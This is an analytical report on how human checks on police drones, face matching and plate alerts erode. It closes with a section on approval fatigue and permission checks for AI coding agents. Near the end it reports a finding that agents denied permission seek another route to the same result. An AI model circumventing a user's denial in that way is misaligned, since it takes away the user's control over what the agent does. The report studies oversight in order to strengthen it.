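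### What "operator" and "supervision" leave open

Both versions of the policy say an "operator" controls the drone remotely, but neither defines the term. In the 2021 version the operator uses a transmitter, which suggests manual steering. The 2026 version adds software at fixed command centers, where an operator may only have to choose a destination. The city announced in November 2024 that its DFR drones would fly themselves to the coordinates of a call. "Operator" can therefore mean someone who steers the drone throughout the flight (in the loop) or someone who supervises while it flies itself (on the loop).

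"Supervision" is just as vague. The 2026 policy permits autonomous functions under the pilot's supervision, but does not require the pilot to watch the video, to be able to take over within a certain time, or to supervise only one drone. In March 2026, a month after issuing the policy, the department received FAA approval for multi-drone operations. A pilot responsible for four drones is arguably supervising all of them, so the department could reduce the attention each one gets without changing the policy. Its robot policy, issued on the same day as the drone policy, is much more precise about what the operator must do.

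The visual observers on New York's roofs are a partial counterexample, because the department kept them after it was no longer required to. It told the inspector general that the FAA had waived the requirement for DFR flights in September 2024, but that it would keep using observers until the technology improved. But the 2026 policy requires an observer only for drones that a pilot flies through video goggles, and an FAA waiver can remove even that requirement. The department could therefore end the rooftop posts without amending the policy.

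### What the flight logs record

The 2021 policy required the log to include the purpose of each flight and the officer who authorised it. Under the 2026 policy, staff document every mission on a form, and software fills in the flight information. The form may still have spaces for the purpose and the authorising officer, but the policy no longer requires either.

Software can record a flight's takeoff time, route and logged-in pilot, probably more reliably than a busy officer would, but it cannot record why someone thought the flight was justified unless a person enters the reason. If another officer asked for the drone, the pilot's name doesn't show who made the decision. The department still requires such details in the log for its ground robots.

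The police department also rejected a recommendation to track whether officers use surveillance technologies as its published policies describe, according to the New York City Department of Investigation. It also refused to require specific reasons instead of boilerplate when TARU asks to film public gatherings. The second recommendation was not about drones, but it concerned the same weakness. An entry that repeats a stock reason satisfies a logging rule but reveals almost nothing about the decision.

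The 2025 amendments to the POST Act require new internal records of which outside agencies receive police data, but not of who decides to launch a drone. Facial recognition gets closer attention. According to New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency* (2025), a companion bill requires biannual audits of how police use it, with the results posted online. The annual audits of the drone policy could examine flights in the same detail only if the department hands over the records.

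### Chula Vista and California's AB 481

California gives elected officials more power over police drones than New York does. AB 481, the state law that brought San Francisco's robot policy to a vote, requires police to give notice and have a policy in place before they acquire drones, and to report every year on how they used them. The city council can object before anyone signs a contract, as the EFF points out, whereas New York's council can only read and comment on the police commissioner's policy.

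The annual report matters because a program's use can change after the council approves it. Police usually justify drones with emergencies such as serious crashes and armed suspects. According to the EFF, a Government Technology analysis found that Chula Vista's drones often flew to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. The EFF writes that high-risk calls "may" be only a small portion of flights but gives no percentages, so this is evidence that police use drones for more than the emergencies they cite, but it doesn't show what share of flights go to other calls.

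These flights are not necessarily misuse. A drone that finds no party at the address of a noise complaint saves an officer a trip, and Chula Vista counts thousands of these avoided trips among the program's benefits. A mental health call can also become dangerous quickly. But a council might accept cameras over people's homes to find a gunman and not to check on loud music. If the annual report gives only the total number of flights, the council cannot tell which of these uses it is being asked to renew.

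A breakdown by type of call would answer that question but would still reveal little about the human decisions behind the flights. Chula Vista and many other cities publish flight maps, which the EFF reports commonly give the route and reason for each flight. A resident can use one to learn that a drone passed overhead on its way to a noise complaint. This information doesn't show whether an officer requested the drone or the teleoperator sent it without a request, both of which Chula Vista allows. It also doesn't show whether the teleoperator had heard something worrying in the caller's voice or was sending a drone to every call within range.

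Flight logs are also limited because they record only flights. When a teleoperator listens to a call and decides that it doesn't justify a drone, that decision doesn't appear in the log or on the map. Yet these refusals are some of the best evidence that a person is exercising judgment. A teleoperator who turns down half of all eligible calls could produce logs that look the same as those of one who approves every call without thinking.

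## Why human checks weaken

A teleoperator who approves every call today may have rejected half of such calls a year ago. Long before police flew drones, researchers were studying this kind of decline in scrutiny, mostly in industrial plants, cockpits and government offices. Some look for the cause in the person doing the checking, others in the organisation that pays for the check or is reassured by it.

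### Skills that fade when machines work well

Designers often automate a job because they think people do it badly, and then leave a person to handle whatever they could not automate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this makes the hard parts of the job harder. An operator who only monitors a process gradually loses the skill of controlling it by hand, and also loses track of its current state. Plant operators who worked by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this, and usually steps in because something has gone wrong. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because operators get so little practice on the job.

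The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a well-known example of how automation can weaken operators' skills. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly manually. One pilot kept raising the nose when lowering it would have ended the stall, and all 228 people aboard died. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where they monitored the automated systems more than they flew by hand. But the cockpit's design also hid each pilot's control movements from the other, so the crash isn't clear evidence of how much the loss of skill mattered.

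Pilots' loss of flying skill probably matters less for police drones. Bainbridge accepted automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and a drone can fly home or open a parachute without its pilot. Losing track of the situation is a bigger problem, because a pilot who switches to a second drone has to work out what has been happening at its location. Bainbridge's explanation would look weak if pilots who rarely intervene took over as well as those who fly by hand every day, but police departments do not appear to have tested this.

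### Failing attention and automation bias

Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot reliably watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Chula Vista kept pilots on its roofs for ten hours a day. Launches and landings gave them something to do, but this evidence suggests that nobody could have reliably watched an empty sky for a whole shift.

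Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an omission error) or to follow a machine's wrong advice (a commission error). The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Students with the aid responded to far fewer events than those who relied on their instruments alone, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

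A newer experiment suggests that the bias is not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and whether the advice was right. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

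| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. It is sensible to rely more on a tested adviser, but police could do this only if they knew how well their tools had performed in tests.

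Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but the public sample took the test three years earlier, and the two groups differed in many other ways. They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably misleading. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 AI trials in total, and the analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice. The rates in the table would also be too low, because people who had already made the AI's mistake could not switch to it.

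Other research also finds less automation bias among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on realistic work. This pattern fits the Copenhagen dispatchers, who sometimes failed to act on correct alerts, but not the detectives who arrested people after wrong face matches.

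Part of the difference may be how easily people can tell that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI that wrote computer code. They missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they were confident the work was correct. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but it suggests a single success can undo the caution that a failure produces.

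A second reviewer may not prevent errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made automation errors as often as people working alone, which is consistent with the failure of Detroit's multiple sign-offs. Researchers could test whether automation bias explains wrong face matches by showing officers the same pairs of photographs with and without telling them that software had chosen one. If officers made as many mistakes either way, the cause would be the resemblance between the faces rather than trust in the software.

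### What departments can count

A police department can measure how quickly its drones arrive, how many patrol trips they avoid and how many staff they require, but it can't easily count the bad flights that a pilot prevented by saying no. At budget time, Chula Vista could easily see what its rooftop pilots cost, but not any collisions they had prevented. Managers can therefore weaken the check without being careless, by acting on the figures they have.

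The time and effort that checking takes also affect the checks that remain. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes University of Michigan researcher Ben Green as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while labelling data, and they corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. In the coding study, people who caught a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, or they may have needed it for the fix, but a pilot who has 10 seconds to approve a launch doesn't have time for either.

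If cost is the main reason human checks weaken, departments should remove expensive roles first, however well they work, and keep cheap ones. This is mostly what happened. Departments removed rooftop observers early, but nearly all still have someone approve each launch, which takes a few seconds and no extra staff. New York's police are an exception because they kept rooftop observers after the FAA stopped requiring them. More cases like this would weaken the explanation.

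### Each approval as the next baseline

A regulator that has allowed one exception may find it hard to refuse a slightly larger one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this process in her 1996 study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA engineers found unexpected damage to the seals on the booster rockets, but the shuttle kept returning safely, so they came to treat the damage as acceptable and to judge each flight against the last safe one.

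The FAA's drone approvals have moved in a similar direction. An exception for dangerous emergencies led to a standard waiver, and then to approval for one pilot to operate four drones. These steps could reflect a regulator learning from experience if the FAA waited for evidence from each one before taking the next. It apparently did not wait with the shielded waiver, which came a month into the Campbell trial.

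A record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a program flies *n* missions without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true collision rate is about 3/*n*. After 25,000 missions, the rate could still be as high as about 120 collisions per million missions. The real rate is probably far lower, but the clean record alone isn't enough to show that.

Precedents that weaken human checks do not always hold. Protesters forced San Francisco to reverse its vote on lethal robots within a week, and a lawsuit forced Detroit to tighten its rules on face matches. Pressure from outsiders may therefore be what interrupts the erosion. But the FAA usually settles drone waivers with the police departments that apply for them, and the people under the flight path have no part in the decision.

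### The person who takes the blame

Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they barely control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the human operator protects the reputation of the technology. This gives an organisation a reason to keep a nominal check even if the person can't prevent an accident.

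After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news reports focused on the operators' mistakes. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but their control room had no gauge that directly showed the reactor's water level. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off.

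Elish chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had traced the fault before the story became widely known.

A police pilot who is legally responsible for four drones, with little say over staffing or software, fits Elish's description closely. This is still a prediction, because no widely reported crash has tested it. If investigators first blamed the department's staffing or the manufacturer after such a crash, that would be evidence against her account. Her description fits wrongful arrests poorly, because the detectives had the time and authority to look for other evidence and it is reasonable to blame them.

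Making someone the legal pilot under the FAA's rule probably does little by itself to make them check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a similar idea with airline pilots in a simulator, and telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

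### Oversight as reassurance

A human check that doesn't work may be worse than none if it persuades the public to accept a tool they would otherwise reject. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. It argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, and that agencies can adopt flawed tools while front-line staff take responsibility for the errors. One of its examples is London police officers who trusted live facial recognition matches too much.

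Facial recognition in American policing fits this argument well. Departments promised to treat a match only as a lead. That promise helped them defend the tool, even though officers in many of these departments made arrests without independent evidence.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accuse companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" as polluters use greenwashing, to make a product look good without showing what the human achieves. They also think the image of a loop is often wrong. In robotics, information flows from a machine's sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back. A detective who reads a face match is not part of such a loop, so the phrase describes a person steering a drone much better than one confirming a match.

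Wilson and colleagues also point to a legal incentive. Some rights under the European Union's data protection law apply only if a decision was made "solely" by automated processing, so an agency can avoid them by adding a person. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how often anyone uses the phrase "human in the loop" to mislead. The school drone company truthfully says that humans fly its drones, but this does not show that the pilots would attack the right person.

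Some evidence counts against the strongest version of Green's argument. He acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that bad oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they argue that oversight can work if an organisation assigns it to particular people, trains them, and gives them enough time and control to intervene. Detroit's detailed rules also did the opposite of legitimising facial recognition, since police now use it far less. Green's argument would not hold for an agency that measured how many errors its reviewers caught and dropped the tool if they caught too few.

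### The case that some checks deserved to go

Some of the checks that departments removed had little value, such as having observers watch for distant aircraft. Bainbridge's own research supports automating such jobs. She concluded that automatic alarms had to do the basic monitoring for rare faults, and that failures lasting only seconds needed an automatic response. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

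Human involvement can also worsen the results of an accurate machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A review of more than 100 studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Performance fell mainly in decision-making tasks and in cases where the AI was better than the human.

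A simple calculation shows why. A reviewer improves a machine's accuracy only if:

share of errors caught × error rate > share of correct results overturned × (1 − error rate)

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors, about the rate in the coding study. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must overturn fewer than 2.1% of its correct results to reduce errors overall. If the machine's error rate drops to 1%, that limit falls to 0.4%. The same reviewer can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as the machine improves.

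This is a strong argument against reviewing everything, but it treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a detective rejects a correct face match, the investigation takes longer, but accepting a wrong one may send an innocent person to jail. So a reviewer who overturns many correct matches could still be well worth having.

Supporters also argue that automation frees people for work that needs judgment. It can do this, as in Miami Beach, where an officer can concentrate on the radio. But a department can just as easily use the time to give the pilot more drones, as the multi-drone waivers allow. Departments do not appear to have published what their freed staff now do, so there is still little evidence for this part of the argument.

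### Which explanation fits which role

Cost and precedent best explain why departments removed human roles. Automation bias and false reassurance are better at explaining why the remaining ones fail.

| Role | Best explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the sky | Cost, then precedent | People were poor at it over long distances and long shifts |
| Flying one drone at a time | Cost and precedent | Software may handle most of the flight safely |
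| Approving a launch | Speed, which leaves less time to think | The role has survived almost everywhere |
| Approving flights as a supervisor | Speed | A supervisor may add little to the pilot's judgment |
| Confirming a plate or face | Automation bias and false reassurance | Some officers may have skipped the check through haste |
| Being legally responsible for a flight | Moral crumple zone | No widely reported crash has tested it |

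The decision to use force has mostly stayed with people. Such decisions arise so rarely with police robots that keeping a person in charge adds almost no burden. This fits the explanation that human checks weaken when they are burdensome. If that explanation is right, a check would be harder to maintain in the school drone program, where the promised speed leaves little time for an officer's approval.

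## Safeguards that keep oversight real, and their use for AI agents

If human checks weaken when they are burdensome, a department can protect them by requiring fewer and testing the ones it keeps. Most known safeguards are inexpensive, but hardly anyone has tested them in policing, so much of the evidence comes from other fields, particularly from programmers who supervise AI.

### Human approval for named decisions only

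A rule can reserve a short list of decisions for people and leave the rest to software. The Policing Project proposes one for police robots, a term it uses to include drones. Human operators would decide where a robot goes or patrols and how it interacts with people and its surroundings. An algorithm could suggest a patrol area, but a person would have to make the decision. The robot could avoid obstacles by itself. Only a human operator could hold a conversation through the robot, and they would first have to give their identity and agency.

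Under this rule, a gunshot alert could not launch a drone by itself, but the drone could plan its own route to an address a pilot had chosen. In Huntington Park, a patrol robot told a woman seeking help to step out of the way. The rule would probably forbid that reply too, because no operator chose it. The rule's weak point is its standard of "a reasonable degree of control", which courts have probably not yet defined, as the Policing Project acknowledges. A department could argue that a pilot supervising four drones meets that standard.

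The best evidence for asking people for fewer approvals comes from programming. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Its users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The gap suggests that people can think hard about a few large decisions while approving many small ones with little thought. However, plans may be easier to disagree with, and a rejection may only mean that the user wants changes.

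A short list becomes a formality when its entries are as broad as "other crimes in progress as needed", a phrase in New York's drone policy. A useful list would name who makes each decision and define the decision as narrowly as "send a drone to this address".

### A judgment recorded before the machine's suggestion

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first tends to look for reasons to agree with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that people record their own view before they see the suggestion. An auditor can also compare that record with the final decision.

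With license plates, for example, an officer would type the plate from the photograph, which takes a few seconds, before the software displayed the stolen vehicle it had matched. In Sherwood, the officer would have typed APX 55X, and the software could have compared it with the matched plate, APX 55Y, and stopped the alert.

According to Baum and Laux, the order matters because a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form a judgment independently of the machine or through it. A detective who starts from a list of similar faces is judging through the machine.

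Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not remove automation bias. Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment answered first, and some still switched to the AI's wrong answer. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it didn't measure how much answering first helped.

No police department appears to require this for plate alerts. Detroit's settlement comes closest, requiring detectives to have independent evidence before they show a witness a suspect's photograph. The safeguard can't catch an out-of-date hot list. Officers may also resent it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike tools that make them rely less on AI. An officer could type anything to reach the next screen, but for plates the software would detect the false entry.

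### A limit on drones per pilot

The FAA lets one pilot fly up to four drones, but it does not appear to have published workload measurements that support that limit. A department could set its own limit by testing its pilots in a simulated shift. It would use fan-out only to choose the starting number of scenes, then add scenes until the pilots began to miss important details. The limit would be one scene fewer than the number at which this happened, and the department would repeat the test whenever the software or the pilots' duties changed.

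The limit on how many drones a pilot supervises should depend on what pilots miss as well as how busy they are. Most of Wing's delivery pilots were slow to react to bad weather despite a normal workload, so a limit based on workload alone would have allowed the number of drones they were supervising.

Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts. These measures don't depend on people noticing their own tiredness, which tired people do badly.

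A department can undermine a limit on scenes per pilot by averaging it over a shift. If it counts two pilots and four scenes as two scenes each, one pilot may be handling all four while the other is at lunch. The flight software could prevent this by blocking any assignment that puts a pilot over the limit, unless a supervisor overrides the block and records a reason.

### Planted tests and override rates

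A department can check whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting an alert it knows is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues call these alerts canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

Anthropic reports a large test of this kind. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission request. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured, and approving the command did not run it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check it was considering as a replacement for human approval.

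| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| At least one of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The human testers would have added only six catches to the automated check. They also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to argue for fewer interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and programmers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But even a programmer who caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate would miss more than half of them.

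To test reviewers, police could plant a plate alert in which one character differs from the photograph, or send ShotSpotter's reviewers a recording of fireworks. They would have to stop each test before it reached officers on the street, because a planted report of a stolen car could lead to a real gunpoint stop. They would also need many tests to estimate accurately how often reviewers catch errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for that person's true rate is about 58% to 92%. If a whole team catches 160 of 200, the interval for the team's rate is about 74% to 85%.

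An override rate, the share of a machine's suggestions that people reject, is much easier to collect but hard to interpret. If 3% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects 3%, but a careless one might also reject 3% and choose the wrong ones. Planted errors can show which reviewer is careless. Trends also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

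They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge employees. Monitoring can also distort the measurement. If a department tells its pilots to reject 10% of alerts, they will reject 10%, including some that warranted a flight. Planted tests also fail when reviewers learn to recognise them. No police agency appears to publish either figure for drone launches or plate alerts.

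### Logs of who decided and why

The Policing Project wants software to record operators' commands automatically. It would also require agencies to disclose, for each deployment, how the robot served an authorised purpose, what kind of incident it was, what data and analytics were involved, and how the incident ended.

Audits depend on logs, as New York's inspector general found when most of the drone records were missing, though logs do not stop a bad decision.

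The Policing Project's list covers only deployments, so it would omit a pilot's refusals. A better log would include them, along with what triggered each request, when it appeared on the pilot's screen and when the pilot answered. Times are harder to fake than reasons. A pilot who approves 50 gunshot alerts in two seconds each can't have listened to the recordings, whatever reasons they entered. Instead of choosing a reason from a menu, the pilot could enter the fact that decided the matter, such as "second caller reports a man down".

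### Expiry dates, audits and the power to disable

A permission with an expiry date ends unless the regulator renews it, which puts the regulator in the loop. Chula Vista's drone waiver, for example, expires in 2029. If there is no expiry date, the regulator is on the loop, because the permission continues until someone stops it.

There is little evidence that expiry dates lead to better decisions, and the FAA now approves its simpler waivers so quickly that renewal could easily become a formality. Renewal would mean more if the department first had to publish its flight hours and close passes. In Detroit, the expiry date wrongly applies to oversight of facial recognition rather than to its use. The court's power to enforce the rules ends in 2028, while the police can keep using the software.

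The Policing Project suggests having state attorneys general or inspectors general regularly audit whether police follow the rules. It also wants independent testing of robots that work close to people, and would require vendors to support their marketing claims about safety and effectiveness with data. That requirement would presumably cover Flock's promise of a "negative response time."

New York's police responded to a critical audit partly by deleting requirements from their drone policy. Auditors should therefore check which requirements a department removes after a critical report. They also need the power to obtain records on time. The Policing Project proposes enforcing the rules either by letting people sue over harm or by creating an independent body that can provide a remedy.

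It would also require vendors to be able to disable or take back robots, or individual features, if an agency breaks the law or the terms of service. This could work quickly and without the agency's cooperation. But a vendor may hesitate to punish its own customer, and Skydio's chief executive has said that weapons are not the company's decision. An independent official who could order the vendor to act would have less reason to hesitate. A remote off switch is also a target for hackers, and it must let an airborne drone land before shutting it down.

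### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the people assigned to this work must be able to do:

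- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

These requirements cover most of what a person needs to provide a real check: information, skill and authority. They omit time, although a person can hardly interpret an output without it. Making people aware of automation bias is also a weak defense against it. Telling airline pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly help, and there is little reason to expect a warning about bias to do more.

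Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd from a camera. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border control, migration and asylum uses, where a mistake can put someone in jail.

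Even where the rule applies, it may be easy to satisfy. A recital, an explanatory passage in the law, says that the system's operator can be one of the two people and that automatic system logs of the separate checks may be enough (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Such logs can show that two people confirmed a result without showing whether either checked it carefully.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each catches 60% of false matches. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the same strong resemblance fools both of them, they still miss 40%. Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff despite several sign-offs, so the miss rate for face matches may be closer to 40%. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the suspect's height or location, would bring it closer to 16%.

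None of this is in force yet. The National Law Review reports that the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The law does not apply to American police departments.

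### Redesigning a gunshot launch

In the fully automatic version that vendors advertise, a drone takes off once ShotSpotter's reviewer confirms a gunshot. Adding only an "approve" button would give the pilot no new information about the sound. Pueblo has such a button mainly because of weather, range and other drones. A redesign has to give the pilot a decision in which human judgment matters, and enough information to make it.

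The following version would do this. The flight times are assumptions, except for ShotSpotter's average review of 43 seconds.

1. The alert arrives. The dock opens and the drone starts up, which takes 10 seconds, but it does not take off.
2. The pilot's screen plays the recording. It also shows recent 911 calls nearby, any permitted fireworks, and other emergencies that need the same drone.
3. Within 15 seconds, the pilot launches the drone, sends it elsewhere or declines, and records the deciding fact. If the pilot does nothing, the drone stays in its dock and the alert goes to a second pilot.
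4. The drone flies to the location in 60 seconds. Until a caller or the video supports the alert, the pilot tells officers only that a sensor has reported a possible gunshot.

| Design | If the pilot does nothing | Time from the sound to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch, which the pilot can cancel | The drone flies | 113 seconds |
| Approval first, then start-up | The drone stays | 128 seconds |
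| Approval during start-up | The drone stays | 118 seconds |

The 15-second human decision therefore delays the launch by 5 seconds, because the drone takes 10 seconds to start up anyway. If the first pilot doesn't answer and the second also takes 15 seconds, the delay rises to 20. On Pueblo's figures, about one victim in every 91 alerts would wait slightly longer for the drone. Since the drone can't treat anyone, the delay matters only if its video gets help there sooner.

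Suppose a gunshot sensor sends an alert from a park with permitted fireworks just as a caller a mile away reports a man with a knife. An automatic system would send the nearest drone to the park, but a pilot can send it to the man with the knife instead. On a quiet night, the pilot should usually launch in response to an alert even without a 911 call, because the sensors are there mainly to detect shootings that nobody has reported.

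Of every 100 flights, 87 find no confirmed shooting, and the redesign would not greatly reduce that number. For those flights, the radio message "possible gunshot, nothing confirmed" would help more, and it adds no delay.

A department could test the design by planting cases like the one in the park during training shifts and publishing how often pilots made the better choice. If pilots approved nearly everything and missed the planted cases, their approval would not be a real check. The department should then improve the screen or the staffing, or stop claiming that a person decides.

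### Approval fatigue with AI agents

Coding agents began with a check much like a pilot's approval, in which the agent waits for the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing an agent makes a person worse at overseeing it. The user has to approve a long series of requests while following a plan that changes faster than anyone can read, and also loses practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge warned. They also argue that if a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later agents will produce more of them.

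The evidence for fatigue is good, because testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The 93% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most requests are harmless. The evidence that oversight erodes skill is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. It relies partly on users' own reports and on an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, a very different task from approving commands. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. They recommend both breaks, which can cure fatigue, and regular work without the AI, which is needed to restore lost skill.

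They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts on the user's authority. They think better explanations would help, but that explanations can be wrong and users rarely read them closely.

Many users have dealt with the requests by turning them off.

| Claude Code users | Share |
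|---|---|
| New users' sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% |
| The same, for users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Sessions that start with permission checks bypassed, mid-2026 | 25% |
| Users who have ever bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, mid-2026 | 62% |

The first two figures are from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would move users from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the interruptions don't show that they would catch a dangerous command.

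Careful reviewers also skip checks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, which is further evidence against relying on awareness. However, the sample was not representative, and the link may arise because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

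Some of the fault lies with the approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it can't show how often approval works, but it does show that a user can read a request carefully and still lack the information to judge it.

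In August 2026 Anthropic began making its automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic has largely replaced a human role, as the FAA did with visual observers, but it published a direct comparison of users and the automated check. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

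### What carries over from drones to agents, and what does not

Agents are harder to supervise than drones in two ways. They act much faster: a session can produce hundreds of requests, while even a busy drone pilot launches only a few flights an hour. Their actions are also more varied, so nobody can list every command an agent might try, whereas a department can write down in advance every kind of call that justifies a drone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that when a user denies permission, agents look for another way to get the same result. This is useful if the user objected only to the particular command, but not if the user objected to the result itself, because the agent may still bring it about.

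A list of named decisions for agents therefore has to describe effects, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, instead of specific commands. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work when agents act too fast for anyone to correct them live, provided people keep reviewing the limits. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish live checks on single outputs from periodic reviews of the whole system, and judge both by how much harm they prevent.

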